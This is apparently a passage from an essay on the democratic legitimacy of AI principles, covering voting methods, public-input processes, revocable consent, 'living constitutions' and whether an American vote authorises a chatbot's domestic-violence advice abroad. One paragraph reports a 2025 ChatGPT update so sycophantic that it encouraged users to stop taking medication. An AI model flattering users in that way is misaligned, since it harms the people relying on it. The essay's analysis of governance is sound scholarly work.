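A model's principles are only one influence on how it behaves, as Anthropic's engineers found when they weighted their training data. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) therefore want collective decisions throughout development. People would help decide whether to build a system for a particular use, what data to train it on, how to label that data, what kind of model to use, what to reward in training, and whether the finished system is good enough to release. After release, they would also influence what sources it draws on.

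Bachmann and colleagues match each decision to a method from voting theory. Suppose five groups have to set the highest acceptable error rate for a system that screens job applications, and they propose 1, 2, 3, 5 and 20 per cent. The median is 3 per cent. If the last group exaggerates and asks for 50, the median stays the same, but the average rises from 6.2 to 12.2 per cent.

They also propose a test of whether public input does any good. Researchers would run a system with and without one group's stated preferences and record how often including them made the result worse for that group. A company could pass this test while ignoring everyone's input, so it would also have to show that the input changed the results.

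The decision about whether to build a system at all matters a good deal for authority. A person who thinks that no chatbot should advise victims of violence cannot express that view by voting on what advice a chatbot should give. Public control over every technical choice would be much harder. Few people have views on model architecture, though many may care about its energy use. Bachmann and colleagues accept that organisations with the right expertise may have to represent them.

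They count everyone affected, including the general public, as a stakeholder, but do not say how to identify these people or how much weight each should have. They also say that shared control does not guarantee good results, so they do not claim that it makes decisions correct.

### OpenAI's doubts about automation

OpenAI called greater legitimacy a key goal of its 2025 study but admitted that a process with many automated parts can be hard to interpret and "may not offer enough legitimacy".

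Better explanations would help with that problem, but not with the lack of actual approval. A model that infers rules from rankings might become extremely accurate, and its proposals would then be strong evidence of what people would approve. But this automation would not give the proposals any more authority, because the people would still not have approved them, any more than Dworkin's card players had agreed in advance to abandon the hand.

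Replacing the software with staff would not solve this either, because employees have no more right than a program to consent on the public's behalf. Letting participants see the proposed rules and accept or reject them would help more. If participants had the final say, OpenAI could safely use models to translate and sort their comments.

### Consent that people can withdraw

Even if the public ratified a model's principles, that would not make them valid permanently. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) object that research on democratic AI concentrates on the period before release, as if public input were a single election. They argue that in democratic theory, the consent of the governed must last as long as a government holds power, and citizens must be able to revoke their consent.

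People also learn things from using a model that they could not have known when they voted. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT so sycophantic that it encouraged users to stop taking their medication. Users complained on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Less striking faults, or ones that affect only a small group, may never attract that kind of attention.

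Dai and colleagues therefore propose a permanent channel through which people affected by a system can report problems. Its administrators would look for patterns across the reports and act on what they find. Dai and colleagues cite the American system for reporting vaccine side effects. Doctors had noticed cases of heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, and analysis of the reports helped show that the added risk was limited to younger men.

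This would be a clear improvement, but reporting a problem does not withdraw consent. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a company running its own channel could ignore the results. People would come closer to being able to revoke their consent if reports had a fixed consequence. For example, a set number of similar complaints from one country could suspend a principle there until an independent body had reviewed it.

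Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, build revision into the text itself. They write about national AI models, with Denmark as their example, and start from Habermas's requirement that everyone affected could agree to a norm. Their constitution would label each provision in one of three ways:

- A settled provision has no serious opposition.
- A contested provision includes a minority version with the same standing as the main one, and records who supports each and why.
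- An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves a question open until developers know where and how people will use the model.

Any participant could propose a new provision or ask for one to be labeled contested, and a committee of developers and citizens would decide on each request. Opponents of a principle would then have an alternative text ready for the next review. If the same group was repeatedly in the minority, anyone could see that from the record.

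Beltoft and colleagues simulated this process with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. In at least 95 per cent of runs, no more than a tenth of the resulting provisions were harmful, even when 55 per cent of citizens were trying to insert harmful ones. But the simulated developers always acted in good faith. Real developers may not, which is one reason to want public control, and the simulation did not test that case. Giving developers three-quarters of the seats made the process almost immune to malicious citizens, but Beltoft and colleagues say it also reduced the citizens' power.

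### The American vote and the rest of the world

In many places, calling the police is good advice for someone who tells a chatbot about violence at home. But Kazeev and Phan cite a count of 67 countries where consensual same-sex activity is a crime. A man in one of them whose boyfriend has beaten him could be arrested if he followed that advice, and no one in his country had a vote on the chatbot's principles.

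| People | Whether anyone asked them | What they can do about the principle |
|---|---|---|
| The 880 who voted yes | Yes | Ask for another vote |
| The 120 who voted no | Yes, but they lost | Ask for another vote |
| Other American adults | No, though the sample resembles them | Complain, switch, or press for a law |
| Users in other countries | No | Complain or switch; some governments could regulate the company |
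| People affected through someone else's use, such as a victim's children | No | Very little |
| The company's staff | They organised the vote | Change or drop the principle at any time |

Only the company can reliably veto or revise the principle. Current practice is similar. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has fully incorporated the results of its public deliberations into its models. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that AI companies exercise a form of "private, unaccountable sovereignty" when they define appropriate behaviour for a global audience. For the man with the violent boyfriend, that description still applies after the American vote.

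The vote did not make the principle correct. However well the Americans discussed it, they were only some of the people it affects, and it does harm that they had no reason to consider.

The claim about evidence is partly right. With a random sample of 1,000, support among American adults who had gone through the same process would be 88 per cent, give or take two points. The vote is also some evidence that the principle suits American conditions, since the participants would probably have known of cases where calling the police had gone badly. It is very little evidence about countries where the police arrest gay men, just as the villagers' vote was no evidence about the hamlet they had overlooked.

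The 120 votes against may be more informative about those countries. Some of these voters may have been immigrants who feared that calling the police would lead to deportation. Their reason would also apply, with a small change, to the man with the violent boyfriend. If the company had recorded it as a minority version, as Beltoft and colleagues propose, its staff might have noticed the danger before the release.

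The vote gives the company authority over fewer people than it gives evidence about. The 880 gave the company permission to apply the principle to them until they change their minds. The 120 are bound too if they took part on the understanding that the majority would decide. Other Americans never agreed to this, so the vote could bind them only if Congress, or another body with authority over them, had set it up or ratified the result. The vote authorises nothing outside the United States. The company may still offer its chatbot there on its own terms, as a shop may choose what to stock, and people who can easily use another chatbot have little to complain about, but the company cannot tell them that the public chose the principle.

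The company could seek authority country by country. Abiri (2026) doubts that a single global settlement would be recognized everywhere and suggests a common set of rules with local additions. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also favors a variety of institutions over one central process. In the example, the common rule might be to help the user reach safety, and each country would decide whom the chatbot should tell people to call. Abiri concedes that small or poor countries may lack the means to enforce their own requirements, and that large companies may not want to adapt their models to each country.

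Local authority would also bring back Kazeev and Phan's objection. A parliament in one of the 67 countries might properly represent its voters and still require the chatbot to send every victim to the police. The company would then have local authority for a rule that endangers the man, and good reason to refuse to apply it. It would have to defend its refusal by arguing that the rule exposes him to arrest for seeking help, because the American vote gave it no authority in his country. That argument would be just as strong if nobody in America had voted.
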